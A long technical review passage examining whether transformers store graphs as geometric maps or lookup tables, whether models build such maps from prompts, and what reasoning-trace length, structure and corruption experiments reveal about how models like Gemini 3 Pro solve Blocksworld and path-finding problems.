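As the fine patterns fade, neighbouring nodes become more alike and the model gives them higher probabilities. This raises the eigenvalues of *C* towards zero. The eigenvalues for the broad patterns reach zero first, and those patterns then stop shrinking. On the small graphs that Noroozizadeh and colleagues studied, training approached a state in which *V* contained only broad patterns and *C* had no effect on them. For a ring of 15 nodes, the model used two of 100 dimensions and arranged the nodes in a circle.

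The pattern with eigenvalue 0.08 has the same sign everywhere and carries little information about position, but it grows slowly instead of shrinking. Very long training could make it dominate and destroy the map.

Earlier theories also connected learned vectors with eigenvalues, but they relied on an outside constraint, such as a limit on vector length. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) reviews one such result for word2vec, a method that learns word vectors from which words occur together. With *d* numbers per word, word2vec approximately learns the patterns with the *d* largest positive eigenvalues in a matrix of word co-occurrences, so the vector length determines how many patterns it learns. The two-layer graph models filtered out the finer patterns even though their vectors had more entries than the graph had nodes.

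This is only a partial explanation. The mathematical argument is informal, and the two-layer model can't store an ordinary lookup table, so it can't show why a deeper network would learn a map instead of one. Maps in transformers are also much less tidy than those in Node2Vec. Noroozizadeh and colleagues conjecture that transformers have the same bias but mix the map with some associative memory.

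A map does not always form. On the 15-node ring, a network with small random starting vectors formed one without any regularisation. With much larger starting vectors and a low learning rate, it stored the links purely as a table. Stronger weight decay or a higher learning rate restored the map. Frontier models start from different values and train on different data, so we can't tell from these experiments which kind of memory they use for a particular set of facts.

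### Storing the answers in the vector

Node vectors can store a graph without mapping the distances between nodes. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) studied facts with several relations, such as a person's mother, spouse and birthplace. These facts form a graph in which each of *N* nodes has *R* outgoing links with different labels. They proved that a one-layer transformer can answer every question about where a link leads, such as which person is someone's mother, if each node's vector is a stack of its *R* answers.

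Each answer in the stack is a code of about 6 log₂ *N* entries, all either 1 or −1. A small feedforward network selects the right one. For question *j*, it computes a penalty of 2|*i* − *j*| for the *i*th answer and applies this to each entry *x*:

ReLU(*x* − penalty) − ReLU(−*x* − penalty)

The penalty is zero for the right answer, so *x* comes through unchanged. For every other answer the penalty is at least 2, which makes both terms zero. The network doesn't need to store particular facts, because it only selects what is already in the vector.

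In experiments, trained models needed smaller vectors than this construction. With 4,096 nodes and 16 relations, they recalled everything perfectly with vectors of 128 numbers, while the proof uses 1,153. Models with frozen random vectors needed at least 512.

Ravfogel and colleagues also tested the mechanism by freezing a trained network, drawing a new set of random facts and calculating node vectors that should encode them. The network answered many questions about the new facts correctly without further training. If its weights had stored the old facts as a table, it could only have guessed. This is more direct evidence of how a model uses its vectors than the similarity between leaves and first nodes in the path-star models.

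A question with several hops, such as who the mother of someone's wife is, costs much more to answer at once. The following table shows how the size of the model grows for *k* hops, leaving out constant factors:

| Method | Layers | Numbers per vector | Width of the feedforward network |
|---|---|---|---|
| No written steps, facts in the layers | *k* | *k* + log *N* + log *R* | *NR* |
| No written steps, answers in the node vectors | *k* | *Rᵏ* log *N* + *k* | *Rᵏ* log *N* |
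| Written steps | 1 | *R* log *N* + *k* | *R* log *N* |

With 16 relations, a node has 65,536 possible answers to four-hop questions, and the second method has to fit all of them into the node's vector. If the model writes out each step, the vector needs to hold only the 16 direct answers. The model selects one and writes that node's name. It then uses the name to look up the new node's vector in the input table. That vector holds the new node's own 16 answers, so the model can repeat the process. A *k*-hop question becomes *k* one-hop questions. This is the role of reasoning tokens under the simulation hypothesis, applied here to a graph stored in the weights.

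Ravfogel and colleagues also proved a lower bound on what a model needs to answer every *k*-hop question without written steps. The bound nearly matches the first two rows of the table when the node vectors are very small or very large, but a gap remains for sizes in between.

They then trained single-layer models on questions of up to four hops over graphs with 2,048 nodes. With written steps and trainable node vectors, the models were almost perfect for every number of relations. Without written steps, accuracy fell sharply as hops and relations increased. This result fits the theory but supports it only weakly, because both constructions without written steps use one layer per hop and these models had only one layer. The lower bound can't explain the failures, because at these sizes vectors of 256 numbers satisfy it even with one bit per number. The models with written steps were also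 trained on the correct intermediate answers.

The theorems are compatible with the path-star result, in which a model directly answers questions of up to ten hops using vectors of a few hundred numbers, because the graphs are very different. The lower bound concerns graphs in which every node has at least two outgoing links and the model must be able to name the end of any route, so the possible answers multiply with each hop. In a path-star graph, only one route leads back from a leaf, and the model can use closeness to pick out the neighbour of the root that lies on it. Closeness would not be enough to name the mother of the wife of a particular person in a large, tangled family network, so even a model with a good map could need written steps for exact answers on such a graph.

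### From symbolic graphs to language models

The evidence for maps comes from small and medium-sized transformers trained from scratch on symbols. The large graphs were all path-stars or the version with two children per node, and the other shapes, such as grids and rings, had only a few nodes. Noroozizadeh and colleagues say it is far from obvious that their findings extend to natural language. In natural language, the name of a station or person can take up several tokens, and texts can describe the same link in many ways. Results are mixed when pretrained models have to answer two-hop questions about real facts without writing out any steps.

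Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear probes on activations from five pretrained models with up to about 14 billion parameters. The probes predicted the answer to a question, such as a person's occupation, from the model's activations at the person's name. On a set of Wikipedia facts that the models knew, the best probes predicted the answer's first token correctly about 54% of the time, compared with 14 to 18% for always guessing the most common answer. As their theory predicts, the activations at the subject's name contained the information, although it was stronger in the middle and upper layers than in the input vectors. The probes found direct facts, so they don't show that large models have maps of closeness over many hops. The researchers also didn't intervene on the activations to test whether the models use this information.

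Measuring a map in a deep network is harder still. Drawing the vectors in three dimensions can make a local arrangement look global, because the drawing method adds structure. Comparing the vectors' directions can miss a map that a probe would find. The two formulas describe pure cases, but each of a real transformer's many layers can transform the node vectors or act as a table. Noroozizadeh and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how to separate the two kinds of memory in such a network, even in principle.

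## Whether a model forms such a map from a problem given in the prompt

A map can explain the Blocksworld results only if the model builds it in its KV cache while processing the prompt. In the path-star experiments of the last section, training shaped the node vectors over thousands of passes through the same links, whereas Gemini 3 Pro had only a prompt that states each link once.

### Small graphs that defeat next-token training

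In *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, models given a path-star graph in the prompt guessed which branch to take, even when the graph had only two branches and the test graphs had exactly the same shape as the training graphs. This was true of small transformers trained from scratch, the pretrained GPT-2 Large and Mamba. The choice would be easy for a model that had built a map of the graph, so these results suggest that transformers don't readily build such maps.

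The model fails in two stages. It first learns to find each later node by a single lookup, because training supplies the correct path so far. The branch choice is then too hard to learn on its own. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this reliance on lookups the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unconscious cues. To check for it, they started the answer with a randomly chosen neighbour of the root. On nearly all the graphs, the models followed that branch to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal.

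Two changes to the training support this account. When the models had to write the path backwards from the goal, they could find each node with one lookup, and even models trained from scratch solved the task. The other change replaced the correct path in the input with copies of a meaningless token, which made the cheat impossible. Most models then couldn't fit even the training data, but on some of the easier graphs, models learned to choose the right branch. GPT-2 Large became accurate first on the nodes nearest the goal, then on nodes progressively closer to the root, which suggests that it learned to trace the path backwards inside its layers. The models that had stored a path-star graph in their weights showed no such order.

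The failure therefore comes from a training method, and that method doesn't cause it on every task. Brinkmann and colleagues' model learned to climb from a goal to the root of a tree through next-token prediction, probably because some goals were close to the root, so it could learn short chains first. Reinforcement learning on final answers also differs from the method that failed, because it doesn't reveal the correct path in advance. The result shows that transformers don't always form a map when one would be useful, but it can't rule out a map in Gemini 3 Pro.

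### Mazes

In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to solve mazes. Each prompt lists the open connections between neighbouring cells in random order, followed by a start and a target, and the model writes the route. Their best model had about 9.6 million parameters and wrote exactly the right route for 82% of new, loop-free 6 × 6 mazes.

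The researchers then trained linear probes to predict whether each side of each cell had a wall, using only the activations at a single token, the marker that opens the route. The activations after the second layer were enough to reconstruct the maze. During training, the models became better at new mazes at about the same time as the walls became easier to decode.

This is a map in the everyday sense, but it isn't a geometric memory. The probes recovered the walls, which is equivalent to a list of direct links between cells, but not how far apart two cells are along the corridors. The smaller of the two main models also had a geometry, with similar vectors for nearby cells. But a cell has the same name and position in every maze, so training could store that geometry in the weights, and it contains no information about a particular maze's walls.

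A probe also can't show that the model uses what the probe finds. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) therefore changed activations in two similar models. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into a few features from a large set. Some features represented individual connections in the maze. Attention heads in the first layer built these features by copying information about the two connected cells to the semicolon after them in the prompt.

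Switching on the feature for a connection that the maze lacked could make a model write a route through the wall. In one of the two models this worked in 35% of cases. Switching features off was less effective. The maze models evidently use what they store, but they store a table of links. This is the associative memory described in the last section, built here from the maze in the prompt.

### A map without planning, and planning without a map

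Models can also build a true coordinate map from a prompt. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained transformers the size of the smallest GPT-2 on walks through 4 × 4 grids, written as text such as "ab EAST cd SOUTH ef". Every example gave the nodes new two-letter names, so the model could learn their positions only from the prompt. One model learned to continue random walks. A second received a walk that visits all 16 nodes once, and had to write a shortest path between two of them. The researchers made a third by training the second further on partial random walks.

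A linear probe could recover a node's coordinates from the random-walk model's activations, most accurately at layer 8 of 12 (*R*² = 0.93, where 1 is a perfect fit). The model didn't use a map for everything. After two or three steps, its next move was always valid, and it strongly favoured going back. Accuracy fell to 71% at around 11 steps, then recovered to over 96% beyond 30, when the walk contained enough information to locate most nodes.

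Baumgartner and colleagues also erased the activations of all earlier direction words at the input to a chosen layer, then had the model complete a loop back to its starting point. For loops of 4 to 12 moves, accuracy was near zero when they erased the activations at an early layer and 100% when they did so at layer 8 or later. By layer 8, the model had moved the information it needed out of the direction words. This is good evidence that the model has an internal state it can use without going back to those words, although the researchers didn't change the coordinates to see whether the answer changed to match.

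The shortest-path models showed no such switch. Their accuracy recovered gradually as the erasure moved to later layers, so they kept using the direction words throughout. They must still have worked out positions somehow, because a walk through all 16 nodes crosses only 15 of the grid's 24 links, and a shortest path often includes links the walk didn't cross. The model trained on complete walks solved every task of the kind it was trained on, but on a 5 × 5 grid it found only 3.6% of the straight paths from one edge to the opposite one.

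This result fits poorly with the geometric hypothesis, because the models that planned did so without a map, and the only model that formed one never had to plan. The researchers attribute the difference to random walks being exploratory. It could also have arisen because the random-walk model learned from all of its training text, while the others learned only from the path at the end.

The map was also much easier to build than one for Blocksworld would be. The walk's moves are listed in order with their compass directions, so the model can find each position by adding the next move to the previous position. In a scrambled list of blocks, the model can't tell from "b34 is on b3" which tower b34 is in until it has found out what b3 stands on.

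### Maps in pretrained language models

The closest match to what the hypothesis requires is *ICLR* (short for "in-context learning of representations"), by Park, Lee and colleagues (2025). They used Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary pretrained model, without further training. They randomly assigned familiar words such as "apple" and "sand" to the cells of a grid, and the prompt was a long random walk over those words. With enough text, the model's average vectors for the words formed the same grid. The vectors also formed a ring when the words were assigned to a ring and the prompt consisted of randomly chosen neighbouring pairs. In layer 6, "apple" and "orange" were still close together because of their ordinary meanings, but around layer 26 they were on opposite sides of the ring, as in the prompt.

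To measure the arrangement, Park and colleagues added up the squared distances between the vectors *h* of linked words:

*E* = Σ ‖*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ‖², over all linked pairs *i*, *j*

If the nodes of the line a–b–c–d are at positions 0, 1, 2 and 3, each link contributes 1 and *E* is 3. Swapping b and c raises *E* to 9. As the prompt grew, *E* fell to its minimum shortly before the model became much better at naming valid neighbours. The researchers also proved that vectors that minimise *E* without collapsing to a point are dominated by broad patterns across the graph, much like those that spectral bias favours in weights.

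In this theory, when a graph has several separate pieces, the patterns with the lowest *E* only mark which piece each node belongs to. If the table is left out of a Blocksworld graph, each tower is a separate piece, so such a map would directly show which clear block is above b3.

However, the graphs in these experiments were fairly small, and their prompts repeated the same links many times. The amount of text the model needed before its accuracy rose sharply also grew as a power of the grid's size. The largest Blocksworld prompts have about 5,000 blocks and give each link once, so extending these results to them is a considerable leap.

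The map could also be a by-product of a simpler process, in which attention mixes the vectors of neighbouring words in the text. This mixing would make the vectors of linked words more alike. Repeated averaging lowers *E* and brings out the broad patterns, even if the model only uses the vectors to copy a neighbour it has already seen.

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, addressed this possibility with prompts that mix walks on two different graphs. At intermediate mixtures, the activations contained both graphs at once in separate directions, which is hard to explain by local copying alone. Replacing activations in the late layers with those from a prompt about one graph almost completely transferred the preference for that graph. They conclude that the model infers structure and copies earlier transitions in parallel. Their intervention changes which graph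 the model follows, but it does not show that the model can use the map to find a route.

### Maps that models can't use

In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether models can use these maps. They call a representation deployable if it affects the response, and inert if researchers can decode it but it has no effect on the response. They confirmed that four open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters form maps of lines and grids of 16 or 25 words.

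In one experiment, the models only had to name a valid next word. They did this reliably when the walk was part of their own unfinished response, but struggled when the same walk was in the user's message, which put a few formatting tokens between it and the answer. The maps were equally good in both cases, if anything slightly better in the second.

In another experiment, the prompt followed the walk with examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the one two cells below it, and the models had to apply the rule to a new word. The best results were about 40%, on the 4 × 4 grid. When Lepori and colleagues wrote out the coordinates of every word, some models exceeded 75%, so the rule was not the main obstacle. The vectors for the words also matched the grid less well in the examples than during the walk.

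The researchers then gave the rule task to Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5, which could write reasoning before answering. Some did fairly well on lines, but accuracy collapsed on grids. When the coordinates were written out, both Gemini models were almost perfect. These results suggest that even strong reasoning models of 2025 had trouble turning a long walk into a usable layout, but little trouble using one described explicitly in text. Newer models may well do better.

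### Plan costs and search inside the layers

A different kind of map would place whole situations, not single blocks, at distances that reflect how many actions separate them. Shlomi, Levy and colleagues looked for such a map in *Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions* (2026), using general-purpose text embeddings from four models, the largest being Llama-3.3-70B. For 21,003 pairs of a state and a goal from nine planning puzzles, including Blocksworld, they compared the distance between the two embeddings with the length of the shortest plan. Once they controlled for prompt length, the correlation was close to zero for all four models, though they don't give the exact coefficients.

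This is only weak evidence against the geometric hypothesis. Such an embedding compresses a whole description into one vector, which may lose an arrangement of individual blocks that the KV cache would preserve. In one of the embedding models, merely reordering the facts in three of the puzzles moved the vector slightly further than carrying out an action did.

Eberle, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *How do LLMs Solve Multi-step Reasoning?*, examined the layers of Llama-3.1-8B during a graph navigation task. The sequences of nodes they extracted from successive layers matched neither breadth-first nor depth-first search. Attention shifted step by step towards the correct path as the model processed the prompt, and the vectors for the goal and its competitor gradually separated. They conclude that the model relies on shifts in which moves it favours, rather than on an accurate map or a step-by-step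 search.

Park and colleagues found grids and rings in this same model. The two results are compatible if the map forms but the model doesn't use it, or if the map forms only after the links are repeated many times. Eberle and colleagues studied what happens inside the layers, so their result isn't evidence against a search in written reasoning.

### How far ahead the activations reach

If a model could read the answer off a map, its activations should contain that answer early in the reasoning. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the final answer from the activations at each reasoning token. They studied Qwen3-32B and a seven-billion-parameter model they had trained with reinforcement learning on their 12 tasks.

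In one of these tasks, Cycle, the prompt lists directed links that form either one large ring or two rings of half the size, and the model has to decide whether a path leads from one given node to another. The probes' accuracy stayed near chance for almost the whole trace and jumped only when the written steps had completed a path or closed a ring. A map like the one in Park and colleagues' theory would separate the two rings, which would immediately determine the answer.

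The pattern was just as sharp when the models had to decide whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times. After the next-to-last digit, the probes gave the right answer a probability of 51% in both models. After the last digit, this rose to 97% in the specially trained model and 94% in Qwen3-32B.

Xu and colleagues also tried to predict the length of the trace from its first tokens. In Cycle, the length depends on how many links separate the two nodes, which a map of distances would show, but the predictions were unreliable. They worked for counting digits, but there the length of the trace can be inferred from the length of the input.

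On common-sense and general-knowledge questions, the early activations did roughly indicate the answer, but the probes were less accurate than the model's own answers without any reasoning. The researchers describe the models' planning as short-sighted, with activations that mostly support the next local step. That fits simulating an algorithm step by step better than following a route on a stored map.

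Each probe reads the activations at only one token, so it could miss a map spread over the cached vectors of many nodes. But the models' accuracy on Cycle questions was close to chance when they couldn't write any reasoning, so if they had such a map, they couldn't get the answer from it directly.

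## What the length and shape of the reasoning text show

Researchers outside Google can't probe Gemini 3 Pro's activations, but they can count its reasoning tokens. Bohnet and colleagues compared that count with the length of the optimal plan, and their result is the strongest published evidence that the model simulates an algorithm in text.

### About 47 tokens per step

For successful plans, Gemini 3 Pro wrote about 47 reasoning tokens per optimal step, and all the series of problems followed the same trend. At that rate, a 22-step plan takes about 1,030 tokens and a 619-step plan about 29,000. Bohnet and colleagues infer that each transition in the search takes a constant number of tokens. A model that looks up a block, notes what has changed and moves on to the next block would produce token counts that rise linearly with plan length.

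A model that found the plan in some other way and then drafted it before answering would also use more tokens on longer problems, because a plan twice as long takes twice as many tokens to draft. This is true whether the model worked through the tower step by step or used a stored map. The published summary for the 22-step problem describes the actions in prose and later lists 20 of them one by one. Writing "(unstack b37 b14)" takes roughly ten tokens, so 47 tokens per step leaves room for several drafts and some checking.

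The search is also too small a part of the trace to affect the ratio much. Removing a block takes two steps, or about 94 tokens. Finding that block takes one lookup, and writing its name takes perhaps five tokens. If the model had skipped the search, its reasoning would have been only about 5% shorter and still proportional to the length of the plan.

The 619-step High Towers problem has about 3,700 blocks, while the 766-step Harvest problem has fewer than 700. If the model listed every tower to find the right one, at five tokens per block, it would use about 30 extra tokens per step on the first problem and four on the second. But the ratio of tokens to steps is the same for both, which suggests that the model doesn't go through the irrelevant towers in its text. It could be tracing upwards from the goal blocks, as the simulation hypothesis proposes, or it might not need to trace anything.

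The failed runs, which the ratio leaves out, cluster at high token counts. Bohnet and colleagues suggest that the simulation needed more tokens than the model could generate. Some clustering would occur even without a token limit, because problems with long plans need long traces and fail more often. A token limit can't explain the failures on shorter problems. Gemini 3 Pro failed a High Towers problem of 301 steps, which should take about 14,000 tokens, yet it solved the 766-step Harvest problem, which should take about 36,000. If some runs go wrong and continue for thousands of tokens, leaving them out makes the relation between plan length and token count look more regular than it is.

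Reasoning text can grow with the length of the plan even when the problem requires no search. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the simplest possible version of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The player pushes one box to the far end of a straight corridor, so the only difficulty is counting the moves. The number of reasoning tokens still rose almost linearly with the length of the corridor. Accuracy fell once a solution needed more than about 25 moves, and a likely reason is that the models miscounted the corridor's length.

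### Whether the steps have to be serial

Bohnet and colleagues also write that the linear relation aligns with the Serial Scaling Hypothesis, which they say shows that sequential decision problems "cannot be shortcut by parallel computation". If that applied to their Blocksworld problems, the model would have to work through them step by step.

In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) call a problem parallel if circuits of moderate size can solve it with a depth that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the input's length, and inherently serial otherwise. One of their examples is a row of cells that repeatedly update according to their neighbours' states. For some update rules, there is no known efficient way to predict the row's state many updates later without computing the states in between. They hypothesize that many-body mechanics, sequential decision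 problems and mathematical question answering are also inherently serial. They prove this for certain sequential decision problems, assuming that some problems in P are inherently serial.

Following a chain of links is parallel rather than inherently serial by Liu and colleagues' definition, because pointer doubling needs only a logarithmic number of rounds. Finding a path in a graph with forks is parallel too, because a model can merge sets of reachable nodes. The full plan for a standard DeepMind problem can also be computed in parallel, because once each block's tower and position are known, addition gives the step at which it has to move.

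Liu and colleagues limit their claims to the worst case and note that particular instances of a serial problem may be easy to solve in parallel. They add that for problems harder than P, the main obstacle is the exponential amount of computation, not its serial order. Optimal Blocksworld planning in general is NP-hard, so it is probably one of these problems. Their hypothesis therefore doesn't directly cover either the problems Gemini 3 Pro solved or the general problem they come from.

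Written steps can still help with graph problems. In *Let Me Think!* (2025), Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues identified graph-connectivity problems on which one long chain of thought works as well as exponentially many short ones combined by majority vote. Short independent attempts are a much weaker kind of parallel computation than a transformer's layers, which can pass partial results to one another. The result is a good reason to let a model write at length, but it doesn't show what the model does with the text.

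### How many tokens a problem needs

A different line of theory starts from how much information a transformer can move rather than how many layers it has. Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Reasoning*, use an idealised model called a bounded attention prefix oracle, or BAPO. It divides the text at an arbitrary point. When the model produces a token, only two things may cross from the earlier part to the later part:

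- a summary of *a* bits, computed without any knowledge of the later part
- up to *b* of the earlier tokens, chosen with knowledge of the later part

Both *a* and *b* stay fixed as the problem grows. Each reasoning token extends the text and allows the model to retrieve something one more time.

Under these limits, deciding whether a directed graph contains a path between two nodes takes a number of reasoning tokens at least proportional to the number of links. The proof constructs two graphs that have different answers but that the model can't distinguish. Their first parts have the same *a*-bit summary, and all the attention goes to decoy tokens, so the model writes the same first token for both graphs. With enough decoys, every later token in a trace that is too short is also the same for both, including the answer.

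A tower of blocks is an easier case because it has no forks. Tomlinson and colleagues call this kind of task pointer chasing. They show that a BAPO can't follow a chain of growing length in a single step, but can with one token per hop. A tower with 309 blocks to remove would need about 309 tokens, however many other facts the prompt contains. Gemini 3 Pro wrote 94 tokens per block, so the theoretical minimum doesn't explain the length of its traces.

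The bounds also can't be evidence against a geometric memory, because the BAPO model excludes one by assumption. A map in the KV cache would hold a processed vector for each of thousands of nodes. In a BAPO, everything computed from the earlier text must fit into the *a*-bit summary, and attention returns only the original tokens. The bounds therefore don't apply to a real transformer if it can build a map of the whole problem, but if it can't, they explain why it has to write out its reasoning.

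Tomlinson and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on graphs with up to 101 nodes and at most three times as many links, and it behaved much as the theory predicts. Its accuracy dropped to chance as the graphs grew when it answered without reasoning, but was nearly perfect with reasoning at every effort setting. Its token use grew approximately linearly with graph size. On tasks that a BAPO can do in one step, token use was much lower and often levelled off. These results are better evidence that the written steps are useful than the Blocksworld ratio is, because the answer is only yes or no, so the model has no long plan to draft.

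A model's usual reasoning trace can be much longer than the task requires. When the researchers turned off GPT-5.2's internal reasoning and told it to reason in exactly 200 words, it remained nearly perfect on graphs with 101 nodes. Limits of 50 and 100 words lowered its accuracy, so some minimum length evidently matters.

### When longer text is not more search

In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), models used more tokens on harder puzzles. Average use rose from roughly 4,000–11,000 tokens on the easiest level to 20,000–61,000 on the hardest, depending on the model. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 5.7% over the same range. Token count had almost no correlation (*r* = −0.05) with a size-adjusted measure of how efficiently the models organised their reasoning.

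Even the link between trace length and problem difficulty can depend on a model's training data. Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, trained a transformer with about 380 million parameters on 500,000 mazes, each with a trace of A\* search. A\* explores the cell with the lowest sum of distance travelled and estimated distance remaining, so the length of its trace measures how much searching a maze requires. On new mazes from the same generator, the model solved 80%, and its traces were about as long as A\*'s. On grids with no walls, it found a valid route in only 5 of 100 cases, and some traces ran to the limit of 32,000 tokens. On another type of maze, the length of its traces no longer correlated with the length of A\*'s.

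Palod and colleagues conclude that trace length reflects how close a problem is to the training data. Their model had learned A\* so narrowly that it failed on empty grids, so the result is weak evidence about models that can solve unfamiliar problems. It does show that trace length can closely match difficulty on one family of problems even when the model has no general search procedure. All the Blocksworld series share a simple structure, and published Blocksworld plans are common.

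In *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues, 2025), reasoning models, including DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, generally wrote less as the problems became harder. The task was to give a complete path through a graph, with a lookahead of 2 to 800. Accuracy fell abruptly to zero as the lookahead grew, and sooner when there were more branches at the start. The reasoning models rarely reached their token limits.

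This can still fit the simulation hypothesis, even though a longer search should take more text, because R1's traces suggest that its searches end early when it misses a link. The researchers read 20 traces in which R1 wrongly reported that no path existed. In 15, it had overlooked a necessary link along the way, and in five it had missed one of the branches at the start. It then followed the wrong branch correctly to its end and gave up. If each lookup has a 1% chance of failing, a search gets through 100 links on average before the first miss, no matter how long the correct path is. Larger graphs also contain more links to confuse with the right one, which would end the search even earlier.

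These look like the mistakes of a model that does search in its text but looks things up unreliably. R1 also struggled with long chains that had no branches, but all the models were nearly perfect when the prompt listed the links in path order, so the difficulty was finding the next link in a shuffled list. Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model, has either done this for hundreds of links in a row or found a way around it.

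### Traces that go in circles

A hard choice can also lengthen a trace without making progress. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) added a start node to the path-star graph, with a single link to the root. Their training traces move one node closer to the goal with probability 0.7 and jump back to the start with probability 0.3. A transformer trained on these traces learns every move except the branch choice. With five branches it can't tell apart, it splits the 0.7 evenly and gives each branch 0.14, so jumping back, at 0.3, becomes the most likely move at the root.

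When the trained model always picked the most likely token, it often bounced between the start and the root. It reached the goal in 5.5% of cases, while choosing a branch at random would succeed in 20%. Sampling tokens according to their probabilities reduced the loops but not the underlying error. In a version where the training traces sometimes tried wrong branches, the model's responses averaged 67.4 tokens, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. On graphs with shorter paths, the model could learn the branch choice, and the loops almost vanished.

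Here the reasoning text gets longer as problems get harder because the model can't make the decision, not because it does more of the work the decision requires. The failed Blocksworld runs with high token counts could be loops of this kind or searches that ran out of tokens, and we can't distinguish the two from a token count.

Pipis and colleagues found a second kind of loop. They trained a model on traces that pick a branch at random, follow it to the end and start again if it is wrong. When the model always picked the most likely token, it kept returning to the same branches and succeeded only 44% of the time, even though its text showed which ones it had already tried. When the training traces slightly favoured untried branches, the model never repeated a branch and always succeeded. The model therefore used its text as a memory of what it had tried only when its training encouraged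 this.

### Search trees from written games

Length is an ambiguous measure, so some researchers study the structure of the search in the text instead. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had 27 models play four-in-a-row on a board with four rows and nine columns. For the 14 models whose full reasoning was available, they used GPT-5 to convert 9,696 traces into search trees. Each branch is a move the model considered, followed by the replies and further moves it wrote about.

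Models that wrote larger trees won more often. GPT-OSS-120B also wrote larger trees and won more often when the researchers raised its reasoning effort from medium to high. They take this as causal evidence that more search improves play. It is good evidence that more reasoning helps, but the effort setting may change other things about the reasoning besides tree size.

The advantage came from considering more first moves rather than looking further ahead. Once the researchers controlled for breadth, depth no longer predicted the win rate. On average, the models looked ahead at most 1.8 moves, counting both players' moves, while earlier research put human players at four to six. The comparison is rough because the human figure comes from a model fitted to people's moves rather than from anything they wrote.

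Chen and colleagues then asked how the trees relate to the moves the models chose. They scored each position *s* with a simple formula *h*(*s*) that counts features such as three pieces in a row, and combined it with the values of later positions:

*V*(*s*) = (1 − γ) *h*(*s*) + γ × (best value among the positions that follow)

"Best" means highest when the model is to move and lowest when its opponent is. With γ = 1, the deepest positions in each branch determine the choice, as in a proper game search, while with γ = 0, only the position right after the candidate move counts. For every model, the value of γ that best predicted its moves was close to zero. Later positions therefore appeared to have little or no effect on the models' choices, even though they were discussed in the reasoning text.

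To test this, the researchers cut paragraphs from the traces of three models and had each model choose a move again. Removing the paragraphs that announced the decision almost never changed the move. When they also removed everything about the chosen branch, the move changed in 32% to 60% of cases, compared with about 1% or less when they removed the largest rejected branch instead. Restoring only the paragraphs about the candidate move and its immediate consequences lowered the rate to 2.5–4.5%. Restoring the deeper analysis as well lowered it by at most another 2.1 percentage points.

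The text clearly influences the choice, but most of the written lookahead seems to add little. However, a paragraph about the candidate move may already contain a verdict that the model reached by looking ahead. If so, the deeper paragraphs mattered when the model wrote them, even though it could later choose a move without them.

Looking only one step ahead helps a model less in a path-star graph than in four-in-a-row. In four-in-a-row, the position after one move is good evidence of whether the move is sensible, but the first node of a branch gives no information about which leaf the branch leads to, so a model that ignored everything deeper could only guess. The game result is a reason not to treat text that looks like a search as proof that a search determined the answer, but it doesn't imply that written lookahead is useless for finding paths.

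The order in which a model explores branches may be more informative than how far it follows them. In *TsuGO*, Bai, Ma and colleagues (2026) extracted search trees from models' reasoning about Go problems in which a player must find the move that saves or kills a group of stones. Stronger models came to the correct first move earlier and kept working on it. Longer reasoning did not necessarily mean better search, and most models still organised their search more like an unguided program than like KataGo, a Go program whose neural network suggests promising moves.

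Bai and colleagues measure search efficiency partly by how much of the tree belongs to the correct move and how early that move appears, so a model that has the answer in advance scores well without searching efficiently. This also makes the order of branches informative in path-finding, because a model that consistently starts with the right branch among many must have had some information about them before writing, from a map or from a search inside its layers.

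## What happens when the reasoning text is altered or removed

If reasoning tokens hold the state of a search, corrupting them should make the answer worse. Under the simulation hypothesis, one wrong block name in a Blocksworld trace should cause errors in the steps that follow. The same mistake should do little harm if the model reads its answer off a stored map.

Some researchers corrupt the reasoning text that a model is trained on, and others alter or remove reasoning text that a trained model has written. A model trained on useless reasoning text can learn to solve problems without it, so its success isn't evidence that other models ignore reasoning text that is useful.

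### Training on traces from the wrong maze

In *Beyond Semantics*, Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) trained transformers from scratch to find routes through 30 × 30 mazes. Each model had about 380 million parameters and learned from 50,000 mazes. One was trained only on mazes and their solutions. Another learned to write a trace of A\* search before each solution. The trace lists every cell the search discovers or finishes exploring, with its distance from the start and its estimated distance from the goal. For a third model, the researchers shuffled the traces, so each maze came with a well-formed trace from a different maze, followed by its own correct solution.

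They tested the models on 1,000 mazes of each of several types:

| Test mazes | Solved, no traces | Solved, correct traces | Solved, swapped traces | Valid traces among the correct-trace model's right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same type as in training | 4.0% | 50.1% | 51.6% | 95.2% |
| Many short dead ends | 2.1% | 49.7% | 51.9% | 96.2% |
| Long corridors | 2.8% | 30.8% | 41.7% | 82.1% |
| Caves with loops | 0.0% | 2.5% | 26.0% | 4.0% |

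The last column comes from a program that replays each trace and rejects it at the first illegal operation, such as entering a wall. On familiar mazes, about one right answer in twenty followed an invalid trace. In the caves, 24 of the 25 right answers did, but that is a small sample. A trace may also be invalid only because it gives a wrong distance for a cell far from the route. These figures alone are therefore weak evidence that the model ignores its trace.

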